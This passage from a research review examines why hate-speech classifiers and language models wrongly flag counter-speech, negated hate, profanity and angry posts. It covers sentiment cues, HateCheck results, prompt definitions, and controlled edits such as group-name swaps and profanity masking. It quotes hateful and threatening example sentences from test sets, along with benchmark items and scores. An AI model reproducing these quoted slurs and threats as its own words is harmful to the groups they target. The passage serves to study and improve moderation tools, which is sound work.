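Specific emotions were no more useful than overall sentiment. Alve and colleagues counted words that a standard lexicon associates with each emotion. Anger words made up 6.7% of the text in offensive tweets and 3.5% in hateful ones, while disgust words made up 6.6% in offensive tweets and 4.7% in hateful ones. The lexicon picks up profanity and insults, which define the offensive label, so a high count of anger words suggests that an abusive tweet is offensive rather than hateful. Adding these counts to the classifier changed its macro-F1 on the Davidson tweets by at most 0.13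 points.

Still, a classifier that gains nothing from sentiment scores may already be using sentiment, because it can learn which words are negative from the text itself. The scores also changed which mistakes it made. Alve and colleagues ran the single-step logistic regression, trained on the Davidson tweets, on HateCheck:

| Harmless HateCheck posts | Wrongly flagged without VADER | Wrongly flagged with VADER |
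|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech | 41% | 46% |
| Negated hate | 28% | 31% |
| Abuse of unprotected targets | 8% | 15% |
| Neutral or positive statements about a group | 20% | 16% |

False alarms rose on three kinds of harmless post with hostile wording and fell on neutral and friendly posts, as expected if the classifier treats negative sentiment as a sign of hate. Overall accuracy stayed at 45%. But these figures come from a single training run, and each difference is 13 posts or fewer. False alarms also rose on reclaimed slurs and on innocent words that resemble slurs, where tone is a less obvious explanation.

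A single word can be a stronger cue than sentiment. In the Davidson tweets, 10.4% of those containing a particular reclaimed slur are hateful, about twice the rate among the rest. The single-step logistic regression misclassified 9.0% of the non-hateful tweets containing that slur as hateful, compared with 3.9% of those without it.

Alve and colleagues also trained a small neural network, but VADER scores didn't significantly improve it either. They didn't have the hardware for larger models such as BERT, which might use sentiment differently because they process words in context.

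### What HateBERT learned from offensive-language labels

The same sentiment scores did help on OLID, a set of 14,100 tweets whose main labels are "offensive" and "not offensive". Offensive tweets have a second label for whether they target someone, and targeted ones have a third for whether the target is an individual, a group or something else. With VADER scores, the single-step logistic regression gained 2.8 points of macro-F1 across the five resulting categories. On whether a tweet is offensive, it gained 2.5 points, from 72.8% to 75.3%.

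Alve and colleagues attribute the gain to the difference in tone between abusive and harmless text. They measured that difference in the Davidson tweets, not in OLID, but it probably exists there too.

OLID is also the dataset behind OffensEval, which Jin and colleagues name as the fine-tuning data for their version of HateBERT. Negativity was therefore a useful cue for the task HateBERT learned, which may help explain why it wrongly flagged 68% of the harmless negative posts in GPT-HateCheck. This explanation is an inference, because neither study looked at which features of a post HateBERT relied on.

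Labels that mark hate specifically might not solve the problem. The classifier trained on the Davidson tweets had learned to distinguish hateful tweets from offensive ones, but it flagged 41% of HateCheck's counter-speech as hateful. The version trained on HateXplain flagged only 13%, but it also caught only 12% of the hateful posts, so it may have flagged few posts of any kind. A more direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of HateBERT on the same tweets, one with labels for offence and one with labels for hate, and compare their errors on angry but harmless posts.

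### Anger, disgust and sadness

VADER measures how negative a tweet is, but doesn't distinguish anger from sadness. *HS-EMO* (Schäfer and Kistner, 2023) examined separate emotions in 1,000 English tweets from the Covid-19 pandemic. The tweets already had labels from HASOC, a shared dataset for research on hateful and offensive content. HASOC labels each tweet as hateful, offensive, profane or none of these, so "offensive" excludes plain profanity. One annotator then judged the main emotion that each tweet's author seemed to feel.

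| Emotion | Hateful (175 tweets) | Offensive (164) | Profane (309) | None of these (352) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 38% | 46% | 44% | 21% |
| Disgust | 33% | 29% | 11% | 9% |
| Sadness | 14% | 5% | 5% | 32% |
| Fear | 7% | 5% | 3% | 14% |
| Joy | 1% | 7% | 21% | 10% |
| Surprise | 4% | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| Unclear or no emotion | 2% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| *First four combined* | *93%* | *86%* | *62%* | *76%* |

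Anger and disgust account for 64% of the hateful, offensive and profane tweets but only 30% of the harmless ones. When sadness and fear are counted too, both groups are 76% negative. Many of the harmless tweets were sad or fearful because they were about India's Covid crisis, while many of the profane tweets were cheerful. A classifier trained on these tweets could learn that anger suggests abuse, but negativity alone would not help it separate abusive tweets from harmless ones.

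Disgust is more closely linked to hate than anger is. About 34% of the disgusted tweets are hateful, nearly twice the 17.5% in the whole sample. Of the angry tweets, 19% are hateful, barely above average, because most are profane or offensive without being hateful.

Schäfer and Kistner found that sadness mostly appears in harmless tweets, and they suggest this is because sad authors are less likely to blame anyone. Angry and disgusted authors tend to attack someone, such as a government or a group of people, for a problem. Sad authors more often reflect on an event or express sympathy for its victims. In one example, the author has coworkers whose friends and relatives are sick or dying in India, and prays for international help without attacking anyone.

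Sad tweets rarely contain profanity or insults, but about 15% of them are hateful, only slightly below the average for the sample.

Only two tweets expressed both joy and hate. One tells someone "This time I am with you!" before blaming China for the virus. Schäfer and Kistner interpret the joy in both tweets as enthusiasm for a group that collectively fuels hatred. Two tweets are too few to show how often hate is joyful, though both come from real users.

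Schäfer and Kistner next tried to improve a hate classifier by also training it on emotions. They trained BERT on the HASOC labels alone, then added emotion training in three ways. The table gives each model's macro-F1 on the HASOC test set, first for all four labels and then for separating harmless tweets from the rest.

| Emotion training | Four labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 79.1% |
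| A separate set of 21,047 tweets with emotion labels | 59.3% | 78.1% |
| HS-EMO | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| Both | 62.8% | 79.0% |

None of the three beat the model without emotion training, though tweets with both kinds of label mostly worked better than the separate emotion dataset. The experiment used only 1,000 such tweets, so it can't rule out a benefit from a larger set.

One person assigned all the emotion labels, so Schäfer and Kistner could not measure how often a second annotator would disagree. The strong link between sadness and harmless tweets may also be specific to disasters, when many people grieve in public.

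### Negative posts on football forums

Football forums contain plenty of negativity unrelated to prejudice. *Catching Stray Balls* (Hill, 2025) analysed 62.4 million Reddit posts from communities devoted to 41 football clubs. A language model scored each post's sentiment from −1 to 1. The average was −0.10 for all posts and −0.56 for the 281,110 posts that contained terms from a hate-speech word list.

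Hill measured the gap with Cliff's delta. For random pairs of posts, one from each group, this is the chance that the first post has the higher sentiment score minus the chance that the second does. The delta was −0.5 for posts with hate terms compared with all posts. If there were no ties, the post with a hate term would be more negative in 75% of pairs. The delta was −0.47 for posts that a toxicity classifier had flagged and a weaker −0.3 for obscene posts, partly because fans also swear when they are happy.

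These effects are large, but Hill identified the "hate speech" posts by their words, and nobody checked whether they were hateful. Alve and colleagues tried a word list released with the Davidson tweets, the same source Hill used for hate terms, and found that 53% of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. Slurs may also lower a post's sentiment score by themselves. The toxicity result has a similar weakness, because if the classifier treats negative posts as toxic, the posts it flags will be negative whether or not they are abusive.

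Negativity would be a very poor way to find hate on these forums, even if every post with a hate term were hateful. About 36% of all posts, or roughly 22 million, are negative, and at most 1.3% of those contain a hate term. Many of the other negative posts are probably about football. The average sentiment on a club's forum was −0.25 during matches it lost, compared with 0.07 during wins. A moderation tool that treated negativity as hate would raise more false alarms when the team lost.

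### Sentiment as part of a hate score

In the widely used Measuring Hate Speech corpus (Sachdeva et al., 2022), some of the correlation between hate and sentiment comes from how researchers define the hate score. The corpus contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. Its 11,143 annotators answered ten questions about each comment they rated. One asks directly whether the comment is hate speech. The others cover sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, inferior or superior status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, and whether the comment attacks or defends a group.

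*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) introduced the method for combining the answers into one continuous score. The method uses a Rasch model, a statistical tool common in educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here it separates how hateful a comment is from how demanding the questions are and how strict the annotators are. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, give the formula as:

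log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

*P*ₖ is the probability that an annotator chooses answer *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next less hateful answer. θ is the comment's hate score. δ is the question's difficulty, which is high for the genocide question because annotators agree with it only for extreme comments. α is high for annotators who are less likely to see comments as hateful, and τₖ sets how hard it is to move up to answer *k*. If θ rises by 1, the odds of the more hateful answer multiply by about 2.7 on every question, including the one about sentiment. A negative answer about sentiment therefore counts as evidence that a comment is hateful.

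In the version of the scale that Sachdeva and Boudol used, the sentiment question can contribute 4 of the 21 possible points, whereas the direct question about hate speech can contribute only 1. The questions differ in value because researchers merged some answers that annotators had not used consistently. Sentiment and respect kept all five answers, worth 0 to 4 points each. The insult question and the attack or defence question are worth up to 3 points each, humiliation up to 2, and the other five questions up to 1 each. These points determine how comments are ranked, since in a Rasch model two comments with the same total from the same annotators get the same score.

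Suppose one person calmly defends immigrants and another does so furiously. Annotators might call the first comment's sentiment neutral and the second's strongly negative, but agree that both defend the group and are not hate speech. The furious comment would still get 2 more points, which would raise its hate score. The other answers could keep that score well below the usual cutoff for hate. But since anger does raise the score on this scale, a classifier trained to predict the score would learn to rate angry comments as somewhat more hateful.

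The scale includes sentiment because it was designed to measure a spectrum from supportive speech through disrespect to calls for genocide, and tone helps to place comments at the milder end. The overlap becomes a problem when researchers use the score to study how hate and sentiment are related, because the sentiment answer is then counted twice. Comparing sentiment with the direct hate-speech question would avoid this.

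### How language models answer the sentiment question

Researchers increasingly use language models to label training data, so if a model misjudges sentiment or confuses it with hate, new classifiers trained on its labels could learn the same error. Sachdeva and Boudol gave the ten questions to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. They compared the models' answers with the median human answer on 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

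The models' average agreement was highest on respect (0.92) and sentiment (0.90), and lowest on whether a comment was hate speech (0.70). Human annotators also agreed with one another more about sentiment than about hate speech.

Another recent study seems to contradict this. *Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations* (Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2026) tested small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on the same ten attributes. The models' ratings matched human ones well on insult, humiliation and attack or defence. On sentiment, respect and hate speech, they were "systematically inverted", meaning they tended to go up when human ratings went down.

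The order of the survey's answers may explain why the models' ratings of sentiment, respect and hate speech come out backwards. The answers about insult, humiliation and attack or defence run from least to most hateful, but those about sentiment and respect start at the negative end, and the hate-speech question lists "yes" before "no". If the models' answers kept the survey's order while the human ratings ran from least to most hateful, sentiment, respect and hate speech would be inverted and the other three would not. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the models mistake hostile comments for friendly ones while correctly recognising insults, which is hard to believe. The question about status also starts at the hateful end, so it should be inverted too if this explanation is correct.

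Differences between the models are a less likely cause. Sachdeva and Boudol's nine models had an average kappa of 0.90 on sentiment, so none of the nine kappas can have been negative. Jradi and colleagues could still use the inverted ratings, because a regression can give them negative weights. Their regression on all ten attributes explained up to 71% of the variation in the corpus's hate scores.

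More worryingly, all nine of Sachdeva and Boudol's models answered "yes" to the hate-speech question more readily than their other answers would predict. After examining the comments with the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol concluded that the models tend to label comments as hate speech when negative language appears near a mention of a targeted group. They suspect that safety training causes this. The pattern resembles a sentiment shortcut, except that it requires a mention of a targeted group as well as negative language, so an angry post about a delayed train would not trigger it.

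The same models were generally less likely than expected to give high ratings on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the local language. About 65% of human annotators called it dehumanising, but only 22% of the models did. The models apparently applied the word "dehumanising" more literally than people did, and "hate speech" more loosely.

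## Functional tests of counter-speech, negation and misdirected anger

Sachdeva and Boudol's language models seemed to respond to negative language combined with a nearby mention of a targeted group. HateCheck's non-hateful posts partly separate these two features. Some are hostile but name no protected group, some name a group in a friendly or neutral way, and others combine a group's name with hateful wording that the writer rejects.

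### The original results

Röttger and colleagues ran HateCheck on four classifiers around the start of 2021. Two were BERT models, one fine-tuned on the Davidson tweets and the other on a separate set of 99,996 tweets. The researchers treated offensive tweets in both sets as non-hateful. The other two were commercial products, Perspective's identity-attack score and Two Hat's moderation tool, SiftNinja. The table gives the share of harmless posts that the BERT models and Perspective wrongly flagged.

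| Harmless post | Example | Posts | BERT (Davidson tweets) | BERT (larger set) | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemnation that quotes hate | "Statements like 'women are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 173 | 73% | 67% | 84% |
| Condemnation that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." | 141 | 71% | 70% | 82% |
| Negated hate | "We shouldn't let immigrants suffer." | 133 | 87% | 88% | 96% |
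| Abuse of an individual | "You make me sick." | 65 | 72% | 45% | 15% |
| Abuse of an unprotected group | "Artists are parasites to our society." | 62 | 65% | 40% | 37% |
| Abuse of an object | "I really can't stand cauliflower." | 65 | 12% | 15% | 5% |
| Positive statement about a protected group | "Immigrants are great." | 189 | 78% | 47% | 46% |
| Neutral statement about a protected group | "I live with two immigrants." | 126 | 79% | 41% | 16% |

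The classifiers rarely mistook hostility towards an object for hate. All three flagged a larger share of negated hate than of genuine hate, of which they caught 76%, 66% and 90%. This is partly because some of the hateful posts contain deliberate misspellings, which the BERT models often missed.

The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets flagged friendly statements about protected groups slightly more often than it flagged condemnations of hate. Negative emotion can't explain this, but the training data might. Hateful and offensive tweets in that dataset are almost equally negative, so the model could not learn to tell them apart by tone. In *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*, Kim (2025) points to mentions of protected groups as a cue it could have learned from, since the hateful tweets almost always contain them and the offensive ones rarely do.

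Kim trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on the same tweets and tested it on a relabelled and slightly extended HateCheck. On average over five training runs, the model flagged 43% of condemnations that quote hate, 52% of negated hate and 34% of positive statements about groups. It flagged only 12% of offensive remarks about individuals and none of the posts about objects. It caught only 43% of the hateful posts, so it flagged posts quoting hate to condemn it as often as posts expressing hate. Results within a category typically varied by 10 to 20 percentage points between runs.

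SiftNinja made few false alarms because it flagged few posts of any kind. Yet it flagged 20% of counter-speech and only 9% of hateful posts. Slurs probably triggered the flags on counter-speech, since some of it contains them. SiftNinja caught half of the hateful posts in the test of slurs, but it also wrongly flagged 81% of the reclaimed slurs.

### Newer language models

A language model can classify posts from a written instruction, without training on labelled examples. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested this with three fairly small models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 XL. They used HateCheck and samples from two other datasets, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and Learning from the Worst, a collection of posts that people wrote to fool a classifier. Only HateCheck allows a breakdown by category. The false alarm rates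 below are averages over many prompts, most of which included a definition of hate speech.

| Harmless post | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Flan-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemnation that quotes hate | 94% | 77% | 85% |
| Condemnation that refers to hate | 80% | 42% | 69% |
| Negated hate | 37% | 8% | 22% |
| Abuse of an individual | 62% | 34% | 44% |
| Abuse of an unprotected group | 59% | 20% | 54% |
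| Abuse of an object | 4% | 0.5% | 9% |
| Positive statement about a protected group | 15% | 3% | 4% |
| Neutral statement about a protected group | 8% | 0.3% | 3% |

Melis and colleagues call Llama 3 their best-performing model, but it misclassified 93.75% of the condemnations that quote hate. All three models handle negated hate and harmless mentions of groups much better than the older classifiers. Most of their remaining false alarms are on counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and hostility towards people outside the protected groups.

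All three are also 13 to 35 points more likely to flag condemnations that quote hate than those that only refer to it. Both kinds of post express disapproval, so the quoted sentence probably causes many of the extra errors.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones do far better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck in September 2026 on DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, and found balanced accuracies of 95.3% to 96.6%. Even if the weakest of the four caught every hateful post and made all its mistakes on counter-speech, it would have flagged only about 35% of counter-speech posts as hateful, compared with about 88% for Llama 3 8B.

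The true figure is probably lower, because the mistakes shared by all four models are concentrated on abuse of individuals. All four were wrong on the same post 9.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent within each category. Wang and Song attribute this to a difference in definitions, since the models label some personal abuse as hate speech and HateCheck does not. A post such as "You make me sick" is hostile to a person but does not show whether the reason is a protected characteristic.

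HateCheck has been public for years, so its posts may be in the training data of recent models. Melis and colleagues suspected this was true of Llama 3. High scores on HateCheck may therefore overstate how well current models would handle new counter-speech.

Wang and Song also found mistakes in the opposite direction. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence as hateful when it named any other protected group. The anger is the same in every version, so emotion can't explain the difference.

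### How the definition changes the errors

Part of the problem may be that a model and a test set use different definitions of "hate speech". Melis and colleagues collected 20 definitions from research papers, social media policies, official documents and chatbots, and broke them down into 14 elements. They built new definitions by combining those elements in fixed wording, so that the definitions differed only in content.

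Their basic definition covers content with malevolent intentions towards a group or individual, motivated by characteristics attributed to the group. They could add a list of characteristics such as race and religion, a note that hate can be implicit, or an exception for attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions. The next table shows error rates on what they call misleading non-hate, which combines counter-speech, negated hate, abuse of individuals and unprotected groups, reclaimed slurs and innocent words that resemble slurs. All the definitions in the table include the list of characteristics.

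| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Flan-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 48% | 35% | 58% |
| Definition with the note on implicit hate | 67% | 28% | 49% |
| Definition with the exception | 54% | 23% | 47% |
| Definition with both | 60% | 26% | 48% |

Llama 3 made the fewest mistakes on these posts without a definition. Telling it that hate can be implicit raised its error rate by almost 20 points, perhaps because this made it more likely to read hidden hostility into the posts. The other two models improved with every definition in the table. For Mistral, the exception reduced errors on misleading posts the most, but errors on indirectly worded hate rose from 19% to 27%.

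The posts were the same under every prompt, so these changes came from the instructions. A developer who tested only one prompt could easily mistake the effect of its wording for a fixed weakness of the model.

In *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Dragomir (2026) looked for errors that no definition of hate speech would fix. Dragomir tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on HateCheck under seven definitions: a basic one, one based on intent, a restrictive one, and four that drew on Meta's policy, Reddit's policy, Croatian criminal law and a theoretical account of what hate speech includes.

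Llama 3's overall accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%, but its false alarms in individual categories varied much more:

| Harmless post | Lowest share flagged | Highest share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Condemnation that quotes hate | 66% (Reddit) | 97% (basic) |
| Condemnation that refers to hate | 67% (Reddit) | 87% (basic) |
| Negated hate | 31% (restrictive and Reddit) | 51% (Croatian law) |
| Abuse of an individual | 55% (basic) | 85% (Croatian law) |
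| Abuse of an unprotected group | 50% (Reddit) | 74% (Croatian law) |
| Abuse of an object | 3% (basic) | 17% (Croatian law) |

The restrictive definition explicitly excludes references to hate speech and statements that criticise it. Llama 3 still flagged 78% of the condemnations that quote hate under this definition, and Qwen flagged 53%. This was Qwen's best result on such posts, but it also missed more hateful posts, 183 compared with 89 under the Reddit definition.

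Llama 3 misclassified 355 posts under all seven definitions, including 195 counter-speech posts, or 62% of the counter-speech in HateCheck. Qwen misclassified 228 posts under all seven, including 135 counter-speech posts (43%). Dragomir concludes that these errors reflect limits of the models rather than unclear definitions. This is convincing for counter-speech, since some of the definitions directly address it.

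However, this may not be a limit of every model this size. Llama Guard 3 8B belongs to the same family as Llama 3 8B but has extra training in safety classification. It flagged only 6% of the harmless negative posts in GPT-HateCheck. The two test sets contain different posts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Including a definition of hate speech in the prompt can also create new gaps. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, the models that had missed more hate against women still did, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. One model also began to miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition does not mention by name.

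### Using a slur and mentioning one

Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word. Someone who insults a neighbour with a slur is using the slur, but someone who reports what the neighbour was called, or explains why nobody should say it, is only mentioning it.

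Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether classifiers can distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it. They took hateful statements and replies that human experts had written to counter them. One reply begins, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". It repeats a hateful claim without quotation marks, as people often do online, so a classifier can't rely on punctuation to spot a mention.

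| Classifier | Counter-speech wrongly flagged | Hateful statements caught |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT fine-tuned on ToxiGen | 24% | 22% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 21% | 67% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 80% |

The version of HateBERT trained on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written toxic and harmless statements, flagged the replies about as often as the hate they answered. GPT-4 separated the two much better, and the difference is clear despite wide margins of error, mostly 5 to 10 points either way.

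Perspective's identity-attack score flagged 21% of these replies, compared with 84% of the HateCheck posts that quote hate to condemn it. Jigsaw may have changed the model between the two tests, but the posts also differ. The HateCheck posts are very short and usually repeat a complete hateful statement. In Gligorić and colleagues' pairs, which also include replies to misinformation, the longest phrase shared by a reply and the original post averaged only 3.4 words.

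Gligorić and colleagues also asked the language models whether each post used or mentioned the harmful wording. GPT-4 misclassified 20% of the mentions in replies to hate as uses. Across replies to hate and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 16% of the posts whose mentions it had misclassified, but only 5% of those it had classified correctly. Failing to distinguish use from mention probably causes some false alarms, though a confusingly written reply could cause both errors.

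The greedy-Jews reply is calm, so anger would be an unlikely reason for a classifier to flag it. But Gligorić and colleagues did not compare calm and angry replies. They found that, besides the mention itself, errors depended on identity terms and on how strongly the writer took a stance towards the mentioned words.

### Counter-speech with the quotations removed

Counter-speech on real forums is often much ruder than anything the experts wrote. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) studied replies to new members of 104 Reddit communities devoted to hate. They used a language model to find the counter-speech and Perspective to measure toxicity. On average, counter-speech scored lower than hate speech but 88% higher than the other replies in the same communities.

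Hickey and colleagues suspected that quotations were inflating the toxicity scores of counter-speech. They removed Reddit block quotes and replaced common slurs with "person", but the average score hardly changed.

Much counter-speech is itself hostile, so quotation can't be the whole reason it gets high toxicity scores. One reply reads "ok incel", which is rude to its target but quotes nothing. Such replies can be toxic in Jigsaw's sense without being hate speech.

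The edits did not remove every mention, though. A hateful phrase without a listed slur stayed in if it was part of an ordinary sentence, as in HateCheck's "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." Hickey and colleagues also compared average toxicity scores rather than the share of posts that a hate classifier would flag. In a hand-checked sample, about 19% of the replies identified as counter-speech were not counter-speech. Their result is weak evidence about short posts that consist mostly of a quotation, such as those in HateCheck.

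### Which feature misleads the classifier

These results show what a breakdown by polarity would hide. To see this, we can treat all of HateCheck's counter-speech and negated hate as negative and compare it with the positive statements about protected groups. The Llama 3 figures are approximate and come from Melis and colleagues' averages.

| Classifier | Harmless negative posts flagged | Harmless positive posts flagged |
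|---|---|---|
| BERT (Davidson tweets) | 77% | 78% |
| Perspective (2020) | 87% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 15% |

Llama 3 flagged only 4% of angry posts about objects, although this table alone makes it look as if Llama 3 mistakes negative emotion for hate and BERT is indifferent to emotion. Llama 3's 73% is an average of very different rates, from 37% for negated hate to 94% for condemnations that quote hate. If the test set had more negated hate and fewer quotations, the apparent effect of negative emotion would shrink without any change to the model.

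The same problem affects HateBERT's 32% accuracy on the harmless negative posts in GPT-HateCheck, which are probably also mostly counter-speech and negated hate.

Emotion might still help explain why the newer models flag counter-speech much more often than negated hate. Counter-speech often adds a negative judgement, such as "deeply hurtful", to the hateful words it repeats, whereas negated hate can be quite gentle. But the difference could also arise because counter-speech often repeats a hateful statement in full, while negation reverses the statement's meaning.

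Anger may also matter only when it is aimed at a person. Llama 3 flagged 62% of abusive posts about individuals but 4% of those about objects. A classifier would produce this pattern if it treated all personal abuse as hate speech, or if it treated anger as hate whenever a person was involved. HateCheck cannot separate these explanations because it has no matched posts that vary the writer's anger while keeping the target and quoted words the same.

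## Controlled edits that change one cue at a time

Editing posts can separate the effect of anger on a classifier from the effect of the quoted insults and swear words that often come with it. A researcher changes one feature of a post, checks that the correct label hasn't changed, and runs the classifier on both versions. Because the rest of the post is identical, any difference between the two decisions must come from the edit.

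Wang and Song show that comparing posts sorted by group can be misleading. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless posts about black people, but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. This gap isn't clear evidence of a strong bias, because eight of the model's 13 false alarms on posts about black people were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On sentences that differed only in the group's name, the false positive rate for sentences about black people was 3.6 points above the average for the other groups, and the true gap could plausibly be as small as 0.2 points.

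An edit that changes both the tone and the correct label, such as turning "I hate immigrants" into "I love immigrants", can't show whether a classifier relies on tone.

Researchers often report the share of pairs in which a model classifies both versions correctly, but this measure adds little to accuracy on single posts. Wang and Song checked it on pairs from HateCheck and on 2,438 pairs of film reviews that people had edited to reverse their sentiment. DeepSeek Flash judged the sentiment of 95.5% of the original reviews and 92.0% of the edited ones correctly. If its errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right in 87.9% of pairs, and the actual figure was 87.7%. Across all the models and sets of pairs, the expected and actual figures never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points.

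The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If a model is 95% accurate on both versions and its errors on them are unrelated, it will get exactly one version right in 9.5% of pairs even if the edit has no consistent effect. A cue matters in general if adding it creates many more flags than it removes.

### Swapping the group's name

Jin and colleagues took 333 HateCheck templates and filled each with seven group names in turn, which gave 2,331 posts. They left out templates with slurs aimed at particular groups, since one slur may be more hateful than another. They subtracted the median score of each template's seven versions from the score of each version, then averaged the differences for each group.

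All five models gave higher scores to posts about gay people, black people and Muslims, and lower scores to posts about women and disabled people. The largest shift was 33.9 points, for ToxDect-roberta on posts about black people. Nearly all of ToxDect-roberta's scores are close to 0 or 1, so a shift this large means that in roughly a third of the templates, it flagged the version about black people but not most of the other versions. Its developers had tried to reduce how much mentions of minority groups affect its scores.

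These shifts also affect more natural posts. Jin and colleagues subtracted each group's average shift from Perspective's scores on GPT-HateCheck. Recall rose from 62% to 78% for hateful posts about women and from 55% to 75% for those about disabled people. Precision fell by only 2 or 3 points. Perspective had apparently missed many of these posts because of the group they mentioned.

Newer models have smaller biases, but some still miss more hate against women than against other groups. Wang and Song used 421 HateCheck templates, 325 of them hateful. For each hateful template, they scored a miss as 1 and a correct flag as 0, then subtracted the average score for the other six groups from the score for women. A template adds 1 to women's total if the model misses only the version about women, and 0 if it misses all seven.

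| Model | Extra misses for women (points) | Hateful templates in which the decision depended on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.6 | 0.9% |

The gap for MiniMax could be due to chance. Hy4 also missed 2.9 points more hate against immigrants than against the other groups.

The models had to give a short reason for each decision. GLM described "I really am just going to murder that woman" as exaggerated frustration with one person, but the same sentence about a trans person as a threat and hate speech. Wang and Song found a similar contrast in 22 of the 30 templates in which Hy4 missed the version about women. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its decision, but these reasons fit the pattern of errors.

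Swapping group names can also rule out the name as the cause of an error. MiniMax flagged 27 of the 173 HateCheck cases that quote hate to condemn it, and these errors were spread evenly across the groups. In some of its explanations, MiniMax identified the insult as a quotation but still classified it as hateful. The quoted words are therefore a more likely cause than any particular group's name.

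### Masking and adding profanity

Ye, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Profanity as a cue*, tested whether language models mistake swearing for hate. They sorted HateCheck's English posts into four groups by whether they were hateful and whether they contained profanity, then edited the posts in three ways. Masking replaces a swear word with a blank marker. Tagging replaces it with a marker that reads "profanity", so the model can tell that someone swore but not which word they used. The third edit adds a general swear word to the end of a post that has none.

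They ran these tests on Perspective, Llama Guard 3 and four general language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B, Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. They published the results of the edits as charts without exact figures, so the table gives only the direction of each change in accuracy.

| Cell | Example | Masking | Tagging | Adding profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, profane | "How much longer will you grunt, you Russian-speaking freaks?!" | Falls for every model, most for Perspective | Falls much less, with slight gains in some cases | Not applicable |
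| Hateful, not profane | "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve" | Not applicable | Not applicable | Hardly changes for language models |
| Not hateful, profane | "The fucking train is late again" | Rises sharply, often to nearly 100% | Rises for larger models asked to reason, falls for smaller ones | Not applicable |
| Not hateful, not profane | "Refugees from Ukraine talk about life under occupation." | Not applicable | Not applicable | Falls sharply across models |

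Masking profanity in harmless posts gave the clearest result, often raising accuracy to nearly 100%. The masking doesn't change the correct label, since a complaint about a late train is harmless with or without the swear word. The swear words must therefore have caused most of the false alarms.

Masking profanity in hateful posts is harder to interpret. The printed rules for sorting HateCheck seem to have rows in the wrong places, because they put harmless swearing in the hateful, profane cell and hateful slurs in the cell for posts that are neither hateful nor profane. If the rows are only mismatched, the hateful, profane cell contains HateCheck's tests of both hateful slurs and hateful profanity. Masking the slur in "You are just a [slur] to me" removes most of the evidence of hate, so a model that stops flagging the post may be right. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that masking changes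 the apparent label of some posts. The much smaller drop from tagging makes sense, since the tag still shows that the missing word was offensive.

Adding profanity can change a post's correct label from non-hateful to hateful. Ye and colleagues chose swear words with no target, but "I live with two immigrants. Fuck." sounds like a complaint about the immigrants. Some of the new flags on originally harmless posts may therefore be reasonable.

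Larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones when Ye and colleagues added profanity to harmless posts. The researchers suggest that scale may increase a model's reliance on individual words. But the models ranged only from 8 to 14 billion parameters, and Qwen was the only family tested at two sizes. Larger models might also be better at detecting that an added swear word can sound hostile. Prompting the models to reason before answering reduced the accuracy loss for larger models and often increased it for smaller ones. The prompt included an instruction to check for profanity first, which may have made the models focus on it.

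Llama Guard 3 was the most accurate model on unedited harmless posts that contained profanity, and on other harmless posts after profanity was added. Ye and colleagues call it more robust than the other models and credit its safety training. Its advantage seems to come more from high accuracy than from small drops in accuracy after editing. When the researchers ranked the models by how much each edit changed their accuracy, Llama Guard 3 was near the middle both for masking profanity in hateful posts and for adding it to harmless ones.

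Ye and colleagues also tested the models on unedited posts from REACT, a multilingual dataset with separate labels for hate and profanity. The table shows accuracy without labelled examples in the prompt, averaged over five combinations of language and target group.

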